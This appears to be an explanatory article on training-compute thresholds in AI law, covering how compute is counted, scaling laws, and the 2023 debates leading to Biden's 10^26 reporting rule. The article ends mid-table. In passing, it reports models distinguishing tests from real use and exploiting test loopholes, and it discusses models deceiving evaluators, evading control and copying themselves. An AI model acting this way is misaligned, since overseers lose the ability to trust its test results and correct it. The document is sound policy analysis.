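# Training-compute thresholds in AI law: rules aimed at the most capable models and defended by the risk of misuse

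## What a training-compute threshold measures and what it is for

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer whose model exceeds it takes on duties, such as telling a government about the model, testing it for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. President Biden set the first such threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), in an executive order that President Trump revoked on returning to office. The European Union chose 10^25, a tenth of that amount, for its AI Act of 2024, and California later wrote 10^26 into a law of its own.

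A training-compute threshold is meant to single out frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from translation to programming, unlike a system that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and counting the operations used in training identifies those companies before anyone has examined a model.

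### Counting the operations

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for using them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the parameters. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far its predictions are off, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This work comes down to multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

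Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Readers of the laws easily confuse it with chip speed, which chip makers quote in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A small group of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a large group running for a month.

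One way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips, the top speed of each, the running time, and the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts that share at between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, because parts of a chip stand idle until data arrives from memory or an earlier step finishes. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work. At 40 per cent of top speed, the chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^26 after about 290 days. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so a developer aiming at 10^26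 would buy more chips instead of waiting. With 100,000 chips, a number that Elon Musk's xAI reached at its Memphis site in July 2024, the run would take about 29 days.

The other method calculates training compute from the model's design. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. For 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed on average by a factor of 1.4. That is much smaller than the factor of ten between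 the American and European thresholds, but it could determine whether a model near one of them counts as above or below it. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the European Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

The thresholds also count all operations equally, regardless of the precision of the numbers used. A chip can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and halving the number of digits roughly doubles the operations it performs per second. Erben and colleagues think ignoring precision does little harm, since a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit numbers.

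It is harder to decide where training ends. Developers begin with pre-training, a single very large run on general text, and follow it with post-training, which teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions or reason at length. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) proposed counting only pre-training, because later stages usually added around 1 per cent to the compute and companies that adapt someone else's model would otherwise have to recount every version. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default every computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about a fifth of its R1 model's training compute into post-training, so the two rules would give R1 different totals.

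The cost of computing rises in proportion to the number of operations. In March 2024 Jack Clark estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the computing alone would cost about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. He assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and added 50 per cent for faults and failed runs.

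### Why compute is a sign of capability

Researchers call the regular link between compute and performance a scaling law. It directly describes the loss, which is a language model's average error when it predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text in pre-training. When a developer increases the compute, along with the number of parameters and the amount of text, the loss falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Predicting the next word well in a chemistry paper, a court judgment and a computer program takes some grasp of all three, so a lower loss has tended to bring better results on many tasks at once, including tasks that nobody had in mind. This is why a high compute count has been a sign of *general* capability.

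Individual abilities improve less smoothly with training compute. Versions of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers. They may well be right, but the jumps still matter to a regulator, because many dangerous tasks also succeed only if every part works.

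The link also changes over time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. At that pace, compute grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 17 months. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, according to a 2024 study that the review cites. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time, which is one of several reasons researchers came to doubt compute as a measure.

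Training compute is less directly related to risk than to capability. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlated with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. Some abilities have worsened with scale, at least for a while. The harm a capable model can do also depends on how many people wish to cause harm, what else they would need, and how well others can defend themselves. For example, a model that could explain how to make a pathogen is less dangerous where DNA suppliers screen their orders. Heim and Koessler, who defend the threshold, therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

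### A filter, and why it cannot be a safety test

Supporters of training-compute thresholds defend them, despite their limits, on practical grounds, the first of which is timing. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate how much compute a run will use before it starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would know this one to three weeks ahead. A government can then ask for strong computer security before there is a model to steal, whereas tests of a model's behaviour have to wait until the model exists.

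The count is also easy to obtain and hard to manipulate downwards. A company could avoid a threshold based on an exam score by tuning its model to do slightly worse on that exam. If it cuts compute to avoid a compute threshold, with methods held fixed, it gets a weaker model, which is the outcome the regulator would have wanted. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. This advantage has so far been largely theoretical, since Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives officials the authority to demand such records.

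Finally, because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today will later cover smaller developers unless it is raised.

Heim and Koessler reject using training compute as a test of safety, since a harmless model can have a high count and a dangerous one a low count. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the authorities and examine the model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. Security measures may apply from the start as a precaution, but a developer who can show that the model is safe should be free to drop them. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the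 Union to assess systemic risks, without treating the number of users as proof of harm. Heim and Koessler add that most rules about AI should not depend on compute. A small program that discriminates against job applicants does harm however little compute was used to train it.

Where to set the threshold depends on whether a government would rather regulate too few models or too many. A threshold above every existing model, as the American one probably was when Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, covers only new models whose abilities nobody has yet seen. A threshold at the frontier, like the European one, lets officials verify what companies report about models already in use, but it creates more paperwork for models that turn out to be harmless.

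### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, however much compute was used to train it. A risk threshold depends on an estimate of how likely some harm is and how bad it would be.

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Example | Best use |
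|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | More than 10^26 operations | An early filter for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | Performance in tests | The model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | A trigger for extra safeguards or a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | The model must not raise the chance of a given loss from cybercrime by more than a set amount | The ideal basis for decisions, once estimates are reliable |

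Older industries commonly use risk thresholds. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and aircraft have a long record from which to estimate such odds. AI has no such record, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would exceed it, and base their decisions on tests for those abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies based on capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues complain that the companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely that was.

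Capability tests measure danger more directly than a count of training operations does, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. The operation count doesn't depend on how the model behaves during testing, which is some reason to keep this cruder measure alongside the tests.

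### Two dangers and a puzzle

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example to make a weapon or break into computers. Officials offer a misuse rationale when they defend a rule by pointing to that danger.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Unlike misuse, it does not require a person who intends harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched both the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no agreed definition of the term. Bengio and colleagues require that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut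 down a model". This definition is easier to meet, since a developer could lose that ability before any damage occurs and still recover it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes people passively ceding control as well as systems that undermine it. The narrower sense is more useful here because a law addressed to individual developers can do more about a system that resists correction than about a whole society gradually handing over decisions.

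An AGI-scale system (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence") can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, including AI research, so it could help build its own successor. Bengio and colleagues note that if each advance speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years, and officials would have less time to react.

A training-compute threshold selects for general capability, the quality that would mark an approach to AGI-scale systems, but governments defended their thresholds mainly by the fear of particular attacks. Biden's order listed first the danger of non-experts making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then powerful cyberattacks, and then models evading human control through deception. If biological weapons were the chief worry, a threshold for giant general models was an odd choice. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised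 biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, need about 100 times less compute. The order did set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that compute thresholds made sense for such tools at all, because data quality matters more there and many more developers would be in scope.

General ability is useful to attackers, because a model that helps a chemist design a medicine may help someone else design a poison. A novice also needs patient advice more than specialist software. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. The risk of misuse was therefore a real reason to watch frontier models, even if it does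 not explain every model the threshold covers.

Whether a threshold is justified by misuse or by loss of control still matters, because the two dangers call for different precautions. Much of the defence against misuse consists of refusing harmful requests, checking customers and protecting the weights from theft, since misuse mostly begins when outsiders gain access to a model. Loss of control could begin inside the company, before any release. To catch it, officials would need to know how developers use models internally and what those models tend to do, as well as what they can do. They might also need the power to stop a training run.

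Governing capacity is what a government needs to oversee AI developers: legal powers, information, technical staff, methods, and habits of cooperation. Even counting the operations used in training requires all five. Officials need the legal power to see a cloud company's records, and information about training runs before they start. They need staff who can read test results, as Clark pointed out in 2024, and enough of them to keep up, since Erben and colleagues mention projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 operations by 2026. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, there was no standard way to measure training compute. Most of the ways they could find to detect an undeclared training run would require governments to work together, because chips and developers are spread over many countries.

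## 2018 to October 2023: from fears about superintelligence to rules about misuse

### Compute as a point of control

In about 2018, researchers began to treat computing power as something a government could control. In May of that year Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated in *AI and Compute* that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Tim Hwang had argued a few weeks earlier, in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that people who studied AI's effects on society paid too little attention to hardware. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a collection of text, but advanced chips come from a handful of factories and developers have to buy, house and power them, so a government has some chance of locating them.

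Concern about misuse is just as old. In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and hostile states could use AI for hacking, drone attacks and propaganda. Brundage and Avin were among those who suggested a compute threshold five years later.

In October 2022 the United States became the first country to use access to chips as a policy tool on a large scale, restricting sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to slow Chinese military work. The rules depended on the chips' performance, regardless of what the buyer meant to train. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* how inspectors could verify a limit on training itself. Chips would store occasional snapshots of a model's weights, and the developer would have to show that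 its declared training runs accounted for those snapshots.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and the signatories wrote that this point had arrived. They feared that machines might one day outnumber and replace people, and they wanted governments to track large pools of computing power.

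The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" would have been harder to enforce than a numerical threshold. A laboratory could have taken "powerful" to mean training compute, test scores or both, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, which the research group Epoch AI later estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, for about two decades. He thought six months was much too short and did not sign the open letter calling for a pause of that length. In an essay for *Time* on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would limit the compute anyone could use for training, including their own militaries, and lower the limit as training methods became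 more efficient. They would also track every AI chip sold and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement.

In May Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, proposed a different use for the threshold in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They wrote that superintelligence, which they defined as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", would eventually need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict release. They also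 suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year, an early version of what people now call pacing.

Yudkowsky wanted a limit on training compute, whereas Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI wanted a threshold above which inspections would begin. The laws that followed took the milder, second form. Altman and his colleagues wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. They thought companies and open-source projects working well below the threshold should not need licences or audits, because the risks of the systems of 2023 seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. In May, OpenAI's founders therefore defended the threshold almost entirely by what future systems might do.

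On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier, although he doesn't believe that AI threatens extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) wrote that he had read the statement as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

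### July 2023: a threshold defended by public safety

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, was the proposal that did the most to link the compute threshold to misuse. Twenty-four people from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote it. Several worked at OpenAI, among them Brundage and Jade Leung, whom Altman and his co-authors had thanked in the May post. Shavit was also one of the 24.

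"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples were helping a "non-expert" make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The first three mainly involve misuse, while the fourth is loss of control. The paper was unsure whether models would develop that way but considered it rash to dismiss the possibility.

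Their case for regulation rested on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Second, a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a public model, because users keep finding ways around the restrictions and the same skill can serve good and bad ends. Third, models spread, and many more people could misuse a leading model than could build one, because training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 but running one cost very little. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

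Their examples also dealt mainly with misuse. They proposed four grades of risk, from models that need no extra restrictions to models that nobody should release, and illustrated each with an example from biology. The safest is a chatbot that answers school-level questions, and the most dangerous is an assistant that could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without help. For the second-highest grade, they suggested checking customers' identities, restricting further training by users, banning some applications and monitoring the model after release.

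Anderljung and colleagues said they defined the frontier by danger so that any regulation would be "clearly tied to the policy motivation of ensuring public safety". Their paper also reports a disagreement among them about how to draft a law. Some would have preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad abilities, for example by covering any model trained with more compute than the models already in use. Regulators could then act without first judging whether a planned model was likely to be dangerous.

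They mentioned a threshold of 10^26 operations only in an appendix, as one option, and said they had no definite recommendation. They liked the simplicity of such a threshold, which was about five times the later estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Like Yudkowsky, they suggested lowering it over time because better methods would make the models below it more capable, but they proposed doing so by a formula based on new models' performance in standard tests. They also noticed that someone could download an openly released model trained with just under the threshold and keep training it until it went over. To close that gap, they suggested light rules on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

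They considered covering only models expected to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. This threshold would adjust automatically as regulators learned more. But a better algorithm or better data could make a model more dangerous than its predecessor even if it used less compute, and officials would need details that companies guard closely to predict this. A fixed number of operations was a cruder threshold but much easier to write into a rule.

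On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments, which carried no penalties, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises to test models and protect their weights covered future models more powerful overall than any then on the market. This wording was close to the pause letter's and also gave no number. The companies agreed to test whether models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, whether they could hack, and what effects would follow from letting them use tools or control physical equipment. They also agreed to test whether a model could copy itself, a loss-of-control concern that the list gave no special emphasis.

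### How misuse rules might prepare a government for AGI

Within about two months, then, the main public reason for special oversight of frontier models had moved from superintelligence towards misuse. If rules written with misuse in mind would also serve for AGI-scale systems, the change cost little. The argument that they would serve has four premises:

1. The trigger tracks general capability, so the rules will cover AGI-scale systems when developers come to train them.
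2. Institutions built on the trigger last until then.
3. Their powers and skills carry over to AGI-scale systems.
4. Talk of misuse draws fewer companies and governments into a race than talk of AGI does.

People have published parts of this argument, though seldom all of it together. OpenAI came close in May 2023, when Altman and his co-authors proposed that companies begin by voluntarily adopting elements of what an international agency might one day require, and that individual countries follow. They expected these early, partial measures to grow into oversight of superintelligence. But they also gave superintelligence as the reason for the measures, so their version lacked the fourth premise.

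Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, gave a Senate committee another version of the preparatory argument in 2023, without appealing to misuse. Senator Gary Peters asked him what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. According to a transcript that a reader posted beneath *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), Matheny replied that he didn't know, but that some steps made sense whether AGI was near or far. He named safety standards with outside tests and audits, and tracking where large amounts of computing go. This argument is hard to dispute, but a measure can be worth taking in either case and still fall far short of what AGI would require.

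The link between compute and general capability had the best evidence behind it in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to the correlation between the number of operations used in training and the breadth and depth of a model's abilities, and they had already proposed a way to address the problem of a fixed number. Justifying the threshold by the risk of misuse creates a further difficulty, because a lawmaker who mainly fears a biological attack has good reason to replace the operation count with a test of biological knowledge, or to extend the law to specialised biological tools. Either change might make the law better at preventing attacks but weaken its connection with general capability. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow tools, even ones designed to find the most toxic compounds, because existing laws could deal more easily with people who build such things on purpose. That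 exclusion was sensible, but later drafters would also have to accept it.

One reason to hope that institutions will last is that they take a long time to build. Anderljung and colleagues warned that setting up a regulator is slow, that AI advances quickly, and that early choices constrain later ones. A government that waits for AGI-scale systems before hiring its first examiners will start too late. Other industries offer some encouragement, since publicly traded American companies still file the annual and quarterly reports that Congress required in 1934.

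But an institution depends on its public justification. If an office's founders had defended it by citing biological danger, officials would have a reason to close it if they came to think that the danger was exaggerated or that companies' own safeguards had dealt with it, even if nothing had changed about AGI. Lasting rules can also have a drawback. Anderljung and colleagues feared that rules made too early would become difficult to change and stop fitting the technology. Legal form matters at least as much as justification, since the companies could abandon their July 2023 commitments without penalty, and a new president could revoke the executive order that followed.

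### Which powers carry over

The strongest objection to the preparatory argument concerns its third premise. Customer checks and refusals guard against outsiders but do little about a model that deceives its own developer or resists correction.

Other measures in *Frontier AI Regulation* work against both dangers to some degree. Security that keeps thieves from copying a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to send them elsewhere. Officials can use a test of hacking skill to judge what a criminal could do with the model and what the model could do on its own. Neither measure would show whether a model is inclined to act against its developer, which an official would most need to know.

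Anderljung and colleagues addressed this by asking for separate tests of controllability, the extent to which a model reliably does what its user or developer intends, alongside tests for dangerous abilities. The controllability tests would include checking whether a model could deceive its evaluators to escape oversight. They expected these tests to be the harder of the two and called them an open area of research. They also wanted developers to avoid large jumps in capability, which regulators might define as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe. Such a rule would use the operation count to slow development, as Yudkowsky's ceiling would have done, though far less drastically.

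Oversight of development is the measure most likely to carry over from misuse to loss of control. Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a licence to release a frontier model, as with drug approval, and possibly another to train one, which they compared to the special certificates that American regulators require for experimental aircraft. They noted that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a company may use a model heavily in-house without ever selling it. A regulator with access during development would see much of what matters for loss of control. The risk of theft gives lawmakers concerned with misuse a reason to grant that access, though the misuse rationale supports it less directly than it supports rules about customers. Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licences for the models of 2023, because they judged that those models did not yet justify the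 burden.

Staff skills may carry over more easily than legal powers. Examiners who have spent years reading test results, auditing security and arguing with developers would have useful experience if the concern shifted from criminals' use of a model to the model's own behavior. Anderljung and colleagues stress the importance of expertise because a regulator with too little of it has to rely on the companies for its understanding and may end up serving their interests. But a biologist who can judge whether a chatbot would help someone grow a virus has no special advantage in judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, so the benefit depends on whom the government hires and what they work on.

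### Attention hazards

The fourth premise comes from a worry about publicity, which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, called an attention hazard. His *Information Hazards* (2011) classified the ways in which spreading true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. With an attention hazard, people may already know the idea, and the danger comes from "the mere drawing of attention" to it (definition reproduced in *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme).

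Repeating a known idea can matter because people with limited time must choose among many ways to pursue a goal. Bostrom imagined an enemy choosing among weapons. If the defenders spend all their time discussing viruses, the enemy learns that viruses are worth investigating. The better the defenders are at identifying their weakest point, the more their discussions help the enemy.

The harmful response to warnings about AGI would be a race to build it. A minister or investor may have known of AGI from films for years without thinking about it. When famous scientists announce that it is close and would be immensely powerful, some listeners will conclude that it's dangerous, and others that they should get it first. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written warnings about AI inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Leahy and Alfour also say that OpenAI, DeepMind and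 Anthropic all have ties to the AI safety community. On this view, speakers who mention only misuse would get some of the same rules without drawing attention to how powerful AGI could be.

Some people have acted on a similar fear. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong by users habryka and OliviaJ, one speaker considers requests to keep quiet for fear that governments would speed up AI. The speaker is unsure but leans towards thinking such requests are good, and dislikes requests to stay out of the media for fear of "well-poisoning", in which clumsy advocates turn officials against the whole cause.

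Avoiding the attention hazard of AGI is a flawed reason to emphasize misuse, because talk of misuse may create another attention hazard. Bostrom's own example was about weapons, and officials who repeat that AI could help a novice build a biological weapon are giving novices the idea. Talk of misuse can also directly encourage a race to build AI. OliviaJ's examples of easily explained dangers include misuse by foreign adversaries, and a politician who fears that China will misuse AI may well decide that the United States should build it faster.

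Timing also weakens the premise. By the end of May 2023, OpenAI's founders had published their forecast of systems as productive as the largest companies, and newspapers around the world had reported the statement on extinction. Speakers in Washington could hardly have kept AGI secret by talking about viruses instead. Their choice of topic might still have affected how much time officials spent thinking about AGI, but nobody has measured whether talking about AGI or about viruses does more to speed development.

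### The dispute over candour

On 24 October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the founders of the London AI company Conjecture, accused many of their allies of dishonesty in the essay that prompted the exchange about Matheny. They had met many people who privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop but, believing a stop impossible, publicly argued only for what seemed feasible. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably misled others about what these people believed. They argued that keeping quiet also made it harder for others to speak and let companies dismiss calls for a halt as a fringe view. Their main target was support for "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to add safeguards when models pass certain tests of capability.

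Eli Tyre connected the charge to misuse in a reply to Leahy and Alfour's post. He had recently spoken with a number of people in AI policy while evaluating grants. His "central example" of selective argument was advocates promoting frontier regulation on the ground that AI could help make biological weapons. He believed that most of them sincerely feared such weapons, but guessed that many feared an AI takeover more and led with weapons because officials would find them easier to take seriously. Tyre did not think this was lying, since people in politics commonly leave things out, although he would call it a lie if someone understated the risk when asked directly. He was still troubled that officials who could act might never hear what their advisers most feared.

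OliviaJ describes, from experience, often being tempted in meetings to mention AI takeover briefly and turn to terrorists, biological weapons and hacking, because takeover takes a long time to explain and is many steps removed from any particular policy. OliviaJ had also heard, second-hand, of a congressional office that took a visitor less seriously after hearing about extinction. These are real obstacles, and a half-hour meeting can't cover everything. But OliviaJ also suspects that a calm recital of "immense potential" and "immense risks" leaves officials unaware that the person across the table thinks everyone might die.

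The evidence here is a few people's impressions of their colleagues. Tyre said he was far from the centre of AI policy, named nobody, and expected some of the people he had in mind to disagree with his account. His comment is about advocates and does not show that the people who drafted thresholds concealed anything. Anderljung and colleagues listed loss of control among the dangers, and the White House commitments included tests for self-copying.

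Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Leahy and Alfour had misread what many advocates believed. He put the chance of disaster at 35 per cent if nothing changed, 25 per cent if a president ordered a pause in scaling up models, 5 per cent under a well-designed regulator that could halt development when necessary, and about 3 per cent with a complete international halt lasting ten years or more. He warned that he had not considered the figures carefully. On these estimates, someone could be very frightened of AI and still sincerely prefer regulation to a simple pause. Greenblatt also denied that silence about the ideal is a lie, since people campaign for cuts in nuclear weapons without adding each time that world peace would be better.

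The comparison helps with only half of the charge. A campaigner for arms cuts leaves out a better remedy, but everyone knows what danger the cuts address. An advocate who leads with biological weapons but fears AI takeover more leaves out the danger that worries them most, so listeners may choose the wrong safeguards. Someone who hears only about terrorists will reasonably ask for customer checks and see no point in inspecting what a company does with its models before release.

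In the same dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the other speaker feared that concealment could also cause a lasting loss of trust later, if politicians discovered that a close-knit group with shared and unusual beliefs had gained influence while playing down its connections. The reaction might resemble the anti-communist purges of the 1950s. Losing that trust would be serious for a regulator, which needs politicians to believe it when it reports something alarming.

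It was already possible in 2023 to speak openly about fears of advanced AI and the policies one wanted. A few days after Leahy and Alfour's post, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *We're Not Ready*. Within a few lines, he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 per cent, wrote that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now", and said he was less sure about a partial pause, the available policy.

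Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for openness in the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He considers softened messages useless at best, because they direct attention to the wrong problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners sense that something is "fishy". His example is a failed California bill on AI safety. He asks why its supporters requested annual reports if they really thought that everyone might die. Politicians took the bill for an attempt by large companies to keep out competitors. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have passed.

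Soares offered the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, as evidence that blunt warnings work. They had asked about seven national security professionals for comments, and five gave strong praise. He also recalled a dinner where the boldest concern other guests raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could begin within three years. This counts against the assumption that politicians aren't receptive to such warnings. However, people willing to read an advance copy aren't typical, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had yet endorsed it in public. A friend of Soares, though impressed by the endorsements, pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't prove the same approach would have worked in 2023.

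Alfour later reached a conclusion like Soares's from lobbying. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he recalls experts warning that politicians could not hear about superintelligence, extinction or binding regulation. He argues that the problem was simply that most politicians had never been told about them. The public's response was less encouraging. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, yet the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes a public that moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. Transformer's article suggests that people who raised the alarm before building a broad coalition left public anger without a political outlet.

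Many people considered misuse a sufficient reason to regulate frontier models, though participants in this debate often assume it was a second-best one. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors warned of malicious use in 2018, before anyone proposed a threshold. Anderljung and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Someone who had never heard of superintelligence could read that and want the most capable general models tested before release. That person would not be hiding another motive, and neither is an official who fears both dangers and lists both.

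On 30 October 2023, six days after Leahy and Alfour published their accusation, President Biden signed the executive order that put the 10^26 threshold into force. Its list of dangers matched three of the four in *Frontier AI Regulation*, in the same order and partly in the same words. It left out disinformation and still ended with the evasion of human control.

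## October 2023 to May 2025: the American 10^26 reporting rule and its repeal

Executive Order 14110 covered privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI, as well as the most capable models. Its training-compute threshold was in section 4.2, where Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were building the largest models or planned to. The section did not require companies to get permission, pass a test or stop training.

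### What companies had to report

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring companies to file reports, and keep them up to date, on any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), a company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from tampering. It had to state who owned and who held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a system into dangerous or unintended behaviour, and explain what it had done in response.

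The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests within 270 days. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: whether a model made it easier for people outside government to obtain and use biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, could use software tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself. A company that had never tested its model for self-copying therefore had nothing to report on that subject.

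Section 4.2 used computing power as a trigger in four places.

| Trigger | Who would report | What they would report |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Its developer | Training plans, security of weights, test results |
| A model trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences | Its developer | The same |
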